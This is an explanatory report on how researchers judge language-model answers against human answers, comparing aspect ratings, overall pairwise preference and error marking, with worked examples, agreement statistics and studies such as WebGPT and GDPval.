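# Measuring language-model answers against human answers with aspect ratings and overall preference

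## The question and the basic ways of rating answers

A language model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of text and can write answers to questions. To find out how good its answers are, researchers often give it questions that people have already answered, then ask other people to judge both answers. Technical questions suit this method. On Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, readers vote on the answers and the asker can mark one as accepted, so researchers can find thousands of questions with a human answer that somebody thought was good.

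Judging answers is harder than collecting them. A researcher can ask people which answer they prefer, how clear and complete each answer is, or where each answer goes wrong, and the choice of method can change how the same two answers compare. This report is about which of these methods deserve trust, and for what purpose. The model answer is the text from the language model, the human answer is the text from a person, and a rater is anyone who judges them, whether a crowdworker, a working programmer or a specialist.

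### One question and two answers

Suppose a programmer has two arrays of strings in Java, `a` and `b`, and wants to know how to join them into one. (An array is a list of values with a fixed length.) Programmers really do ask this on Stack Overflow, but both answers below are invented. The human answer is short:

> Use a stream:
>
> ```java
> String[] both = Stream.concat(Arrays.stream(a), Arrays.stream(b))
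>                       .toArray(String[]::new);
> ```

The model answer is longer:

> Java arrays have a fixed length, so you cannot add the elements of `b` to `a` directly. You can copy both into a new array instead:
>
> ```java
> import java.util.Arrays;
>
> String[] both = Arrays.copyOf(a, a.length + b.length);
> System.arraycopy(b, 0, both, a.length, b.length);
> ```
>
> The first statement copies `a` into a longer array, and the second copies `b` into the free space at the end. The elements keep their order. If either array is null, this code treats it as empty. If you expect to add more elements later, an `ArrayList` may suit you better because it can grow.

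Both pieces of code do the task, but the human answer omits the two import lines its code needs to compile. The model answer contains a false sentence: if either array is null (meaning there is no array), the program stops with an error. The example includes this mistake for illustration, so it isn't evidence of how often models make mistakes.

A rater typically sees the question at the top of a page, two answers below it labeled "Answer A" and "Answer B", and then a form to fill in. Most disagreement between researchers is about this form.

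### Formats for the rater's judgment

Whoever designs the form has two decisions to make, and they are independent of each other. One is whether raters judge each answer alone or against the other. An absolute rating is a score for one answer on a fixed scale. A pairwise comparison is a judgment of two answers against each other. The other decision is whether raters judge a single named quality, which is an aspect, or the answer as a whole. Together they allow four kinds of question:

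| | Absolute rating | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| One aspect | How clear is answer A, from 1 to 5? | Is answer A clearer than answer B? |
| The whole answer | How good is answer A overall, from 1 to 5? | Which answer do you prefer? |

Both questions in the top row produce aspect ratings. The question at the bottom right produces an overall preference, which is a single choice of the better answer, all things considered.

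Many forms use Likert items, which are questions with a short ordered scale of replies, named after the American social psychologist Rensis Likert. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) describes a rating from 1 to 5 as the usual format for judging machine-written text. Likert items can also compare two answers, though people tend to associate them with absolute ratings. In *An empirical study of ChatGPT-3.5 on question answering and code maintenance*, Kabir, Hassan and colleagues (2023) had Java developers say whether one answer was significantly better, slightly better, no different, slightly worse or significantly worse than the other, first in readability and then in informativeness. The developers also marked each answer as correct or incorrect, or said they were unsure. Finally, they had to pick the answer they preferred overall.

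Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Are We Ready to Embrace Generative AI for Software Q&A?*, used absolute ratings. Raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 on six aspects, including correctness, clarity and conciseness, and gave another score for overall quality. They also answered separate questions about whether the answer fully addressed the question and whether it contained a factual error. An overall score differs from an overall preference because a rater may give both answers a 4.

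### What the aspects mean

Six aspects matter most for technical answers, and these are the senses they have here:

- Relevance is how directly the answer responds to the question.
- Readability is how easy the text is to read, given its words and sentences.
- Clarity is how easily a reader grasps what the answer means.
- Completeness is how much of what the asker needs the answer contains.
- Conciseness is how free the answer is of material the asker does not need.
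- Correctness is how free the answer is of false statements and faulty code.

An answer can do well on one of these aspects and worse on another, as the array example shows. The model answer explains why a new array is necessary, includes the import line and mentions a more flexible alternative. All of this makes the answer more complete, but much of it also makes it less concise. The human answer is about as concise as an answer can be, but it leaves the asker to work out the imports. Even readability and clarity can differ, though they sound like the same thing. The human answer takes a few seconds to read, but a beginner may not know what `String[]::new` does.

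The field has no standard list of aspects. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, a 2026 meta-analysis of evaluations of machine-written text, sorted 7,418 differently worded names for qualities into a taxonomy of just over a hundred. Some of those names differ only in spelling or phrasing. A worse problem is that one name can have several meanings, which Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025) set out to fix in *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions*. They tie readability to common words and short, simple sentences. When Kabir and a co-author compared answers themselves, separately from the developers, they judged readability by whether the answer clearly explains the solution, which is closer to clarity as defined above. In *When LLMs Over-Answer*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked hardware engineers which answer gave the better reading experience, and called that readability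 too. Readability scores based on these three definitions therefore measure different things.

Informativeness is even more awkward. Belz and colleagues point out that it can mean either that a text packs a lot into few words or that it supplies enough information for the purpose. The human answer about arrays could reasonably be rated higher under the first meaning, and the model answer under the second. In such cases, they advise going by the question that raters actually answered, whatever the researchers called it.

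Raters can judge correctness by counting errors, and an answer with none has reached the top of the scale. Most other aspects, such as clarity, have no such maximum, because someone can usually make a clear answer clearer. Belz and colleagues base their taxonomy partly on this distinction between qualities judged by countable errors and those judged by a more general sense of goodness.

### The win rate

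When raters choose between two answers, the usual summary is the win rate: the share of comparisons in which they prefer the model answer to the human answer. If every comparison ends in a choice, then

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{\text{comparisons the model answer wins}}{\text{all comparisons}}$$

Suppose ten raters compare the two answers about arrays and seven prefer the model answer. The model's win rate is 70%, and its preference margin, the distance from an even split of 50%, is 20 percentage points. Studies normally pool many questions, so ten raters who each judge five pairs produce fifty comparisons and one overall win rate. If raters can report a tie, the study also needs a rule for counting ties.

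### Blinding, answer order and agreement

Raters who know that a machine wrote an answer may mark it down or up for that reason. Blinding means hiding from raters which answer came from the model, and it requires more than deleting names. Kabir and colleagues let their developers look things up online but asked them to avoid Stack Overflow, where they might have seen and recognised the human answer. Xu and colleagues barred their raters from searching for the original post. They also asked raters at the end to guess which answer was the machine's, to test directly whether they could tell despite the blinding.

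Randomizing the order of the answers deals with a separate problem, which is that raters may favour whichever answer they read first. If two answers are equally good but raters pick the first one 60% of the time, a model answer that always comes first will win about 60% of comparisons because of its position. Randomizing the order for each comparison returns the expected win rate to 50%, since each answer is equally likely to come first. The raters' bias still adds noise to the results.

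A study can randomise the order of answers without hiding their sources from raters. Hu and colleagues randomised the order but printed each answer's source beneath its title. They had some reason to, since one of their questions was whether the model answer covers the core of the accepted human answer, and a rater could hardly reply without knowing which was which. But the same raters also judged readability with the sources in view.

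Then there is the matter of whether raters agree with one another. The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same judgment. Suppose two raters each compare the same twenty pairs of answers:

| | Rater 2 prefers the model answer | Rater 2 prefers the human answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 prefers the model answer | 11 | 3 |
| Rater 1 prefers the human answer | 1 | 5 |

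They agree on 11 + 5 = 16 pairs, or 80%. Some of that agreement would have come about even if neither rater had read a word. Kappa is a statistic that corrects for this. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, give its general form as

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect by chance. In the most common version, Cohen's kappa, chance means that each rater picks at random but keeps to their own overall rate. Rater 1 prefers the model answer in 14 of the 20 pairs (0.70) and rater 2 in 12 (0.60). By chance both would pick the model answer in 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42 of cases, and both would pick the human answer in 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12. So $p_e$ is 0.54, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.57. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than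 chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

The correction matters most when one side wins nearly every time. Suppose each rater prefers the model answer in 18 of the 20 pairs, with both choosing it in 16 and never both choosing the human answer. Raw agreement is again 80%, but chance agreement is 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.82, so kappa is about −0.11. The raters share a liking for model answers but show no agreement about which pairs are the exceptions. Other versions of kappa define chance differently. If chance means that each rater tosses a fair coin, $p_e$ is 0.50 and kappa is 0.60 in both cases, so researchers should report which version they used. Vanbelle and colleagues note that the usual practice with more than two raters is to average over all pairs.

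### Three ways to reach a verdict

Some argue that researchers should ask for a single overall choice. The rater reads both answers about arrays and picks one. Someone who writes Java every day might pick the one-liner and a student the explanation, since each can weigh brevity against detail according to their own needs. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* that this method is practical because raters who only compare answers don't have to learn and apply a precise definition of every criterion.

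Others would score each aspect separately, because they think an overall preference for the model answer alone does little to help someone improve the model or decide when to rely on it. Aspect scores might show that the model answer was more complete but less concise than the human answer, which suggests something to change.

The remaining option is to mark errors and missing content. A low correctness score does not show where the error is. *Text Generation* (2024), a review of the field, also notes this limitation of ratings. A rater who marks passages would underline the sentence about null arrays. A rater with a checklist of points every good answer must contain would record that the human answer is missing its imports. Both records are specific enough for someone else to check.

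A study can combine these methods. Hwang and colleagues had raters compare long research reports from several AI systems and rank them overall with gold, silver and bronze medals. In a separate task, raters flagged irrelevant passages and scored how fully each report covered what they expected. When the results conflict, researchers still have to decide which to believe, and the three schools disagree about that.

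Supporters of aspect ratings and of overall preference disagree about whether raters can judge one aspect at a time. If a good general impression of the model answer raises its scores for clarity, completeness and correctness alike (a halo effect), six scores may contain little more information than one preference. They also disagree about averaging the scores. Averaging a 5 for completeness with a 2 for conciseness assumes that the steps on both scales are equal in size and that the two aspects matter equally, and the person asking about arrays may accept neither assumption. An overall choice avoids that calculation, but a win rate doesn't show whether raters preferred the model answer slightly or strongly, or whether they noticed the false sentence. Error marking requires raters who know enough Java to spot that sentence, and some judgment of how much it matters to a programmer whose arrays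 are never null. The result of each method also depends on the researchers' choice of human answer, the raters, and the number of judgments.

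## The case for asking which answer is better overall

Supporters of a single overall choice point out that the same flaw matters more to some askers than to others. For example, the human answer about arrays is missing its import lines. That doesn't affect a programmer whose file already contains them, but a student starting from an empty file gets code that won't compile. A rater who has just read the question can take this difference into account, unlike a scoring formula fixed before the study.

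### Letting raters do the weighing

Suppose raters give the human answer 2 out of 5 for completeness and 5 for conciseness, and give the model answer 5 and 2. To turn these scores into a verdict, somebody has to choose a weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

$$\text{overall score} = w \times \text{completeness} + (1 - w) \times \text{conciseness}$$

With equal weights, both answers score 3.5. An experienced programmer who mostly wants brevity might have a $w$ of 0.2, so the human answer would win by 4.4 to 2.6. For a student with a $w$ of 0.8, the scores would be reversed. A study that sets $w$ at 0.5 for everyone would report a tie, even though each person clearly prefers one of the answers. Researchers could set a separate weight for every question, but they would need to understand each asker's situation as well as a good rater does. Asking for an overall preference leaves the weighing to the rater,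 who can also depart from the formula. For example, a rater can reject a clear and complete answer because its code deletes the wrong files.

An overall choice also lets raters consider qualities that the form's designers didn't think to include. For example, a rater can judge an answer worse because its tone is patronising or because it relies on a library function that the maintainers plan to remove.

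Raters may also use the same scale differently. A lenient rater might give the human answer 4 and the model answer 5, while a strict one might give them 2 and 3. Both think the model answer is better. But if the lenient rater sees only the human answer and the strict rater sees only the model answer, the human answer scores higher, 4 to 3. Asking each rater to choose between the two answers avoids this problem because the raters don't need a shared scale.

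Finally, supporters argue that users choose between answers too, since someone with two answers will end up using one of them. This seems their weakest argument, because many users have only one answer and must decide whether to rely on it, and the better of two answers may still be too poor to use.

### WebGPT, an early example

OpenAI was using this design well before it created ChatGPT. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a version of GPT-3 to search the web and write answers with references. Most of their questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The results are now dated, but the study shows two quite different ways to ask for an overall preference.

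In one study, the human answers came from people who had used the same text-based browser as the model. Raters followed a long procedure in which they could mark how well references supported each claim and compare the answers on separate qualities such as coherence, before giving a final rating for overall usefulness. The instructions suggested a rough order of priority, with unsupported claims near the top and irrelevant material near the bottom, so the researchers had partly decided in advance how much each quality should count. For most of the project, raters were required to give only the final rating in nine out of ten comparisons.

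The other comparison used the highest-voted answers from Reddit. Nakano and colleagues worried that their detailed criteria might not match those of real users, so they hired new raters and gave them much shorter instructions. These raters compared the answers' accuracy and coherence, then judged which would be more helpful to the person who asked, "all things considered".

Raters preferred the best model's answers to those of the people using the browser 56% of the time, and to the Reddit answers 69% of the time, with each tie counted as half a win. Nakano and colleagues trusted the 56% figure more, because many Reddit questions attract only a few low-effort answers and the model's style differed from Reddit's even with its citations removed. Short instructions let raters weigh an answer as a user would, but, as Nakano and colleagues conceded, they also make it harder to know which criteria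 raters used.

WebGPT offers modest evidence for asking which answer is better overall. Nakano and colleagues trained a second model to predict which answer raters would prefer, using only the final ratings. Training it on some of the more detailed judgments as well did not significantly improve its predictions. The final ratings may already have contained most of the useful information, but the result may equally reflect the limits of that model or of the training method.

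### GDPval and its expert judges

The main modern example is GDPval, a set of work tasks that OpenAI published in 2025. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals from 44 occupations, including software developers, nurses, lawyers and mechanical engineers, with an average of 14 years of experience. Each task consists of a request based on the professional's own work, often with files to consult, and a deliverable, the finished work that the professional produced in reply. A conference poster also titled *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) shows a task in which a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii must turn notes and screenshots into a printable guide to handling reservations. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours, so GDPval is better evidence about overall preference as a method than about short answers to technical questions.

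The full set has 1,320 tasks, of which 220 are public. For the public tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues gave other experts in the same occupation the request and files, and asked them to rank two or more unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison took over an hour on average, compared with about ten minutes for WebGPT's longer procedure. Every model attempted each task three times and three experts judged each attempt, which makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. The blinding was imperfect, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude models often wrote in the first person, and Grok, xAI's model, occasionally mentioned its own name.

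In the original results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 performed best. Experts judged 47.6% of its deliverables to be as good as the professional's or better.

The experts' choices reflected much that an ordinary list of aspects would miss. More than half of the PDF files that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares, a flaw that a researcher would be unlikely to list on a rating form in advance. Patwardhan and colleagues then instructed GPT-5 to inspect its pages as images, check its work for errors and avoid unnecessary length. The squares disappeared and GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points, but the new instructions changed too many things at once to attribute the increase to removing the squares alone.

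Presentation may also have helped decide which model came first. Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5, which finished behind it, stood out for accuracy. A defender of overall preference would say that clients pay for a presentable document as well as correct sums, and that experts in the occupation know how much each is worth. A sceptic would suspect that appearance swayed the experts more than it should have. The win rate alone can't show which of them is right. In September 2025 The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* highlighted a chart in the paper that breaks results down by file type. Claude's win rate was 46% on PDFs but only 14% on plain text, the format closest to a Stack Overflow answer, where GPT-5's was 22%. That fits the sceptic's suspicion, but Patwardhan and colleagues caution that text tasks also tend to come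 from different occupations.

An overall preference doesn't show why an answer won, and the usual remedy is to ask the rater for reasons. GDPval's experts wrote a justification for each ranking, which adds little work when someone has already spent an hour on the comparison.

### What 71% agreement means for one comparison

Patwardhan and colleagues put the agreement between their experts at 71%. It is tempting to read this as 71 pairs of experts in every 100 giving the same verdict, but the calculation gives partial credit for near misses. It scores a preference for the model deliverable as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a preference for the human deliverable as 0. The agreement between two experts with scores $H_1$ and $H_2$ is

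$$1 - |H_1 - H_2|$$

averaged over pairs of experts who judged the same deliverable. Two experts who make the same choice score 1, two who make opposite choices score 0, and an expert who reports a tie scores 0.5 with anyone who picks a side.

Coin tossing would score 50% on this measure, and picking at random among all three verdicts would score 56%, because ties earn so much partial credit. The unrounded figure of 70.8% is clearly better than chance, but less impressive than it looks on a scale from 0 to 100. With 50% as the chance level, it corresponds to a kappa of about 0.42. Patwardhan and colleagues did not report kappa because their scores have an order. That is a reason to avoid the simplest form of kappa, but a weighted kappa can handle ordered scores.

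For a single comparison, it helps to ask how often one expert would pick the deliverable that most experts prefer. Suppose there are no ties and that this probability, $q$, is the same in every comparison. Two experts agree when both side with the majority or both go against it, so

$$q^2 + (1 - q)^2 = 0.71$$

which gives a $q$ of about 0.82. Under these assumptions, one expert's verdict contradicts the majority view in roughly one comparison out of six. A majority vote among three experts would match it about 92% of the time.

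Real comparisons surely vary in difficulty, however, and a very different mixture also produces 71%. If 42% of comparisons were so clear that every expert agreed, and the other 58% were toss-ups on which experts agreed half the time, overall agreement would be 0.42 + 0.29 = 0.71. An expert's choice in a toss-up would not show which deliverable is better, and asking more experts would only show that they are split. The truth probably lies between these two cases. Patwardhan and colleagues found that agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's and less likely to win. A single verdict is therefore likely to be least reliable in close contests, which people most want to resolve.

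A separate exercise shows the problem more directly. Patwardhan and colleagues took GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the professional's and asked other experts how bad the failure was. In 23% of the ratings, the new expert said the model's work was actually better than the professional's.

Some of this disagreement may not be error. If raters ought to weigh qualities according to their own needs, two competent accountants can prefer different spreadsheets and both be right. An agreement rate mixes such differences with carelessness and fatigue. Giving the same expert the same pair again some weeks later could help separate them, since people who reverse their own choices are probably not expressing a stable need. More time per comparison doesn't seem enough to remove the disagreement. WebGPT's raters reached 73% agreement, with the same half credit for ties, in minutes per comparison rather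 than the hour GDPval's experts spent, though they were comparing much shorter texts.

Disagreement over single pairs matters less when a result pools many pairs. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), a panel of 105 researchers compared research ideas written by language models and agreed on overall quality only 56.8% of the time, yet the ranking of the models stayed stable when the panel's membership varied. But random disagreement still pulls a win rate toward 50%, however many judgments are pooled. If $q$ is 0.82 and most experts would prefer the model deliverable in 90% of comparisons, individual experts will choose it in only about 76%.

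### Newer results and automated judges

Models have improved a great deal since the first GDPval results. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reported that the model won or tied 70.9% of comparisons judged by human experts. The 2026 poster, which describes the same kind of blinded expert comparison, puts the top model at roughly 74%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* then reported 83.0%. The newest such figures are in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (April 2026), which lists 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro but does not state whether the judges were people or a model. OpenAI's results tables for its next generation, in *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), contain no GDPval score.

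Expert time is expensive, which gives researchers a strong incentive to use a model as the judge instead. Patwardhan and colleagues built an automated grader from GPT-5 and found that it agreed with human experts 66% of the time, 5 percentage points less than the experts agreed with one another. Chance agreement would be 50%, so the grader achieved about three quarters of the experts' margin over chance. It did worse on the output of OpenAI's own stronger models, which fits earlier evidence that language models favour their own writing. It also could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, some of which required internet access. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend using human experts.

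More recent model judges may be better, but the published checks are small. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used a Gemini model to compare AI work with GDPval's professional deliverables. The judge agreed with human experts in 23 of 32 cases (72%), but with so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 84%. The 72% is also not quite comparable with the experts' 71%, because this check treated wins and ties as the same verdict.

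The most current rankings of the latest models on these tasks no longer use the professionals' work directly. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* compares models with one another in blind pairs and converts the outcomes into Elo ratings, which chess uses to rank players from wins and losses. In November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866 points, on a scale that sets one version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. In *WorkFactory*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model as the judge to estimate ratings on the same benchmark for models they had trained. Claude's 266-point lead over DeepSeek means that its work usually beats DeepSeek's, but the lead does not measure how often an expert would choose Claude's work over a professional's.

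## The case for rating each quality separately

A developer who learns that raters usually prefer a competitor's answers still doesn't know what to change. Their model's answers may contain errors, omit something the asker needed or take too long to read. Supporters of aspect ratings want raters to record such differences directly. Their more basic objection to overall preference is that it mixes up what the answers are like with what a particular rater values.

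The student who mostly wants completeness and the experienced programmer who mostly wants brevity can agree on every score for the two answers about arrays and still prefer different answers. A panel with equal numbers of each kind of rater would produce a win rate of 50%, the same rate expected from a panel comparing two identical answers.

Readers of a study can apply their own weights to aspect scores, but they can't recover those scores from a win rate. Supporters of overall preference trust the rater to weigh the qualities, even though the rater is seldom the person who asked the question and the study's readers may have different needs from both.

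### Why experts disagreed about the better answer

Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) studied how raters do this weighing in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*. (This is not the Xu team that studied Stack Overflow answers.) They hired 13 experts in biology, physics, chemistry, economics, law, computing and history, all with at least a bachelor's degree in their field. The questions came from two Reddit forums, with 20 pairs of answers in each field. Of the 140 pairs, 75 paired a popular human answer with one from text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, and the other 65 paired a popular human answer with a less popular one. Each expert judged all the pairs in their field, for a total of 260 judgments. They chose the better answer, said whether the choice was difficult and explained it in a paragraph, spending 15 to 30 minutes on each question.

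The model is from 2022, so its results are out of date. The experts preferred its answers 61.8% of the time on average, with every field weighted equally, but the rate ranged from 24.4% in history to 90% in economics and law. Agreement among the experts is more relevant here. In the four fields with more than one expert, kappa was 0.40 for economics, 0.50 for physics, 0.52 for biology and 0.65 for history. The experts agreed less when one of the answers came from the model than when people had written both.

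Their explanations suggest why. One question was how a loudspeaker can vibrate at several frequencies at once, and one answer compared sound to waves meeting in the ocean. A physicist rejected that answer because ocean waves are transverse and sound waves are longitudinal, meaning they vibrate in different directions relative to their travel. Another preferred it because the comparison was easy to picture. The two could easily have agreed that the ocean answer was clearer but less accurate, and a form with separate questions about clarity and correctness would have let them record that.

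Xu, Song and colleagues think experts can disagree in this way without either being mistaken, because good answers have many qualities, some of which conflict, and how much each should count is highly subjective. They conclude that an overall score for answer quality "is not meaningful", and recommend that researchers instead ask about qualities such as completeness, factuality and ease of understanding.

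That conclusion seems too strong. Two experts in the same field chose the same answer about 80% of the time, so they evidently had much in common. Xu, Song and colleagues also didn't have the experts rate each aspect, so they couldn't check whether agreement would have been higher. More recent evidence suggests that the gain may be small. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), 149 American physicians compared answers from current AI systems on accuracy, completeness and three other aspects. Agreement ranged from 74.1% to 76.9%, not far above the 71% and 73% that GDPval and WebGPT reported for overall judgments. The tasks differed, and the calculations may have too, but physicians clearly still disagree when they judge one aspect at a time.

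Xu, Song and colleagues also had a technical reason for their conclusion. They tested 12 automatic measures of answer quality and found that none reliably predicted which answer people would prefer overall, though one designed to check facts predicted judgments of factuality better than the rest. These results mostly reflect the limits of the software of the time. A more lasting worry is that picking the longer answer matched the experts' choice 68% of the time, almost as often as the best measure (69%). Someone who has only a win rate can't tell whether raters liked longer answers for what they contained or just for being longer.

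### What experts and crowdworkers mention

Xu, Song and colleagues compared 50 of the experts' explanations with 50 that crowdworkers had written for WebGPT. For each explanation, they noted which of nine aspects it mentioned and which had decided the choice. The experts mentioned factuality 36 times and the crowdworkers 20 times. Completeness decided the choice 12 times for the experts and 6 times for the crowdworkers, who more often based their choice on conciseness or specific detail. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor in both groups.

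If these differences are real, the same pair of answers could win or lose depending on who judges it, and the win rate alone would not show why. But the differences may partly reflect how the comments were collected. The experts had to quote any factual errors and say whether each answer covered the whole question, which encouraged comments about factuality and completeness. The crowdworkers' comments were optional, much shorter (an average of 46 words against 174), and about different questions. The samples of 50 are also small enough that a gap of 12 to 6 could well be chance, though a gap of 36 to 20 is unlikely to be.

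Even so, expertise probably explains part of the difference. One expert noticed that a Reddit answer wrongly said that blood thinners break down clots. WebGPT's crowdworkers generally judged factuality by whether the answer's sources supported it, so they were unlikely to catch an error on a point the sources did not cover.

### A profile of answers to hardware questions

More recently, Hu and colleagues used aspect ratings in a study of questions about hardware languages such as Verilog, which engineers use to describe digital circuits. They collected 6,246 Stack Overflow questions with accepted answers and sampled 363 with the same mix of tasks. For each sampled question, they took an answer from one of four models at random: Qwen3.5, DeepSeek-V4, GPT-5.4 or Gemini-3.1. Nineteen engineers with one to three years' experience compared these answers with the human ones.

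The engineers marked an answer as redundant if its core contained repeated, overlapping or off-topic solutions, and as verbose if it included background or summaries that the question didn't require. They also said which answer read better.

| | Human answers | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Marked as redundant | 4.4% | 65.7% |
| Marked as verbose | 5.8% | 69.1% |
| Preferred for readability (6.6% ties) | 35.1% | 58.3% |

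An engineer could evidently find a model answer padded and still prefer to read it. If the engineers had given only an overall preference, the results would not have shown the padding, whichever answers won.

Hu and colleagues used these ratings to decide what to fix. They built a system in which several copies of a model play different roles and debate which of an answer's alternative solutions to keep. The system then trims the surrounding text to suit the type of question, keeping design notes for someone who wants new code but deleting a restatement of the problem. The average number of solutions per answer fell by 37%, from 4.00 to 2.51, and the surrounding text became 31% shorter. The average score that a language-model judge gave the core of the answers rose from 3.71 to 4.67 out of 5.

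This is good evidence for aspect ratings, but it is incomplete. Hu and colleagues checked the judge against human scores on 40 answers and found close agreement, but they didn't have the engineers repeat the readability comparison. Some of the text that the system removed may have been what made the model answers pleasant to read.

The ratings in the table may also be biased, because the engineers could see which answer came from a model. Anyone who expected a chatbot to ramble may have looked harder for padding, though this is unlikely to account for gaps of more than 60 percentage points. The readability result is less certain, because the lead is only 23 points and knowing the source could have raised or lowered it.

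Most questions had only one rater. When a second person rated some of them, the two agreed 91.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.84, but these figures are averages over all the aspects. People can usually agree on whether an answer offers three solutions, while which of two answers reads better is more a matter of taste. Hu and colleagues concede that single ratings leave more uncertainty in such subjective judgments.

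Their definition of redundancy is also questionable. They count offering several solutions as a fault, because an engineer with a broken circuit usually wants one fix. Under that rule, the model's answer about arrays might lose marks for suggesting an `ArrayList`, even though that could be the most useful sentence for someone who hasn't settled on a design. Aspect ratings were supposed to let readers decide how much each quality matters, but researchers make some of that decision for them when they define the aspects.

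The engineers also judged whether each model answer covered the core of the human answer. They found full coverage in 50.7% of cases, partial coverage in 41.3% and none in 7.7%. Because the human answer was the standard, this aspect could not show that a model answer was better. If an accepted answer from 2013 recommends a workaround that newer tools have made unnecessary, a model answer that gives the direct method would count as missing the core. Hu and colleagues accept that a low score need not mean an error, since many questions have several good solutions, but they had no direct rating of correctness. Their form would not have recorded the false sentence about null arrays, and it did not ask for an overall preference, which would have shown which answer the engineers would have used.

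### When aspect ratings and preferences come apart

Studies that collect both aspect ratings and overall preferences show what each can miss. In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (Sevgi, Antaki and colleagues, 2025), nine eye doctors compared two answers to each of 100 case descriptions. One answer came from AMIE, a medical AI system from Google, and the other from the doctor who had written the case. A resident (a doctor still in training), a more experienced fellow and a senior consultant judged each case without knowing the source of either answer. Each chose the answer they preferred and rated both on five aspects of diagnosis and treatment.

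Raters preferred AMIE's answer 52.7% of the time, close to an even split, but AMIE led on all five aspects, often by a wide margin. Raters considered its proposed investigations appropriate in 88.7% of ratings, compared with 56.0% for the human answers, and its treatments in 82.3%, compared with 54.0%.

The choice of aspects may explain some of this. To get the top mark for investigations, an answer had to propose a comprehensive set or rightly propose none. AMIE's instructions required a prioritised list of investigations, whereas the doctors wrote out their usual reasoning in whatever format they liked. None of the five aspects gave credit for brevity, which may have been one of the human answers' strengths.

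Raters at different career stages also seem to have wanted different things. Residents chose AMIE's answer in 67% of comparisons, fellows in 55% and consultants in 36%. A resident may well welcome a full list of tests that a consultant would find tedious. There were only three doctors at each level, so the figures could partly reflect individual taste. The blinding was also weaker than it sounds, because the same doctors reviewed AMIE's bullet-point analysis of every case in another task. Still, a hospital that relied on the near-even overall result might conclude that it hardly matters which answer its doctors read, although it seems to have mattered quite a lot to the residents and consultants.

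Conversely, raters can score two sets of answers about equally on each quality and still prefer one overall. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*, Lozano, Ihara and colleagues (2026) had specialists judge four unlabelled summaries of the research on a clinical question. A fellow specialist wrote one, and systems built on three language models, which are no longer current, wrote the others. The specialists' summaries and those from Anthropic's Sonnet, the best of the models, scored 9.14 and 9.12 out of 10 for correctness and tied at 9.52 for conciseness. Their scores for completeness and usefulness did not differ significantly either. Yet raters picked the specialist's summary as their favourite in 26 of 50 cases, about twice the rate expected by chance.

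The raters' comments mentioned the quality of the references, details such as drug doses, and how well the author had drawn the sources together. The rating form barely covered most of this. For correctness, completeness and conciseness, raters started from 10 and took off a point for each flaw, so an unusually helpful insight could not raise a summary's score. The biggest gap between the specialists and Sonnet, 8.14 to 7.34, was in usefulness, the only scale on which raters gave a general impression. With only 50 evaluations, that gap fell just short of statistical significance.

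This is a weakness of aspect ratings, and some researchers consider it decisive in fields where quality is hard to define. Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, argue that preferences work better than lists of criteria in such fields. They had 16 contract law professors make 2,918 blinded choices between answers to students' questions. The professors chose the model's answer over a colleague's about 75% of the time.

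Salinas and colleagues had no ratings of separate qualities from the professors, so they tried to explain the preference for model answers by using software to measure features of the text, including length, structure and a reading-ease score that stood in for clarity. Longer answers won more often, but answers with better reading-ease scores won slightly less often, and all the features together accounted for only part of the models' lead. From almost three thousand expert judgments, they could tell that the professors liked something about the model answers beyond length and style, but not what it was, which a question or two about accuracy and clarity might have revealed.

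The professors did make one separate judgment, which was whether an answer seemed likely to mislead students or hinder their learning. They flagged 12.06% of their colleagues' answers for this, but only 3.53% of the models'. The win rate could not have shown this difference, since the losing answer in a pair may be safe and only slightly less helpful.

### How to word an aspect question

Careful wording can prevent some of these problems, and the most important rule is to ask about one quality at a time. In *Comparative performance of nine large language models on professional Parkinson's disease tasks*, two specialists used a single five-point scale for an answer's overall quality, completeness, clarity and usefulness. A clear answer that omits half the treatment might get a 3, and so might a complete but muddled one, although the two need different corrections.

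Even a detailed count of errors loses information when researchers combine it into one total. In *Evaluating the Performance of LLMs in Drafting NIH Data Management Plans* (2026), 21 evaluators marked errors in plans for storing and sharing research data. The similar totals, 147 errors in the plans people had written and 153 in those from a Llama model, hide a difference in clarity. The Llama plans averaged 2.52 clarity errors per evaluator, compared with 1.52 for the human plans, while the rates of completeness errors were almost the same. Someone improving the Llama plans should therefore start with the wording.

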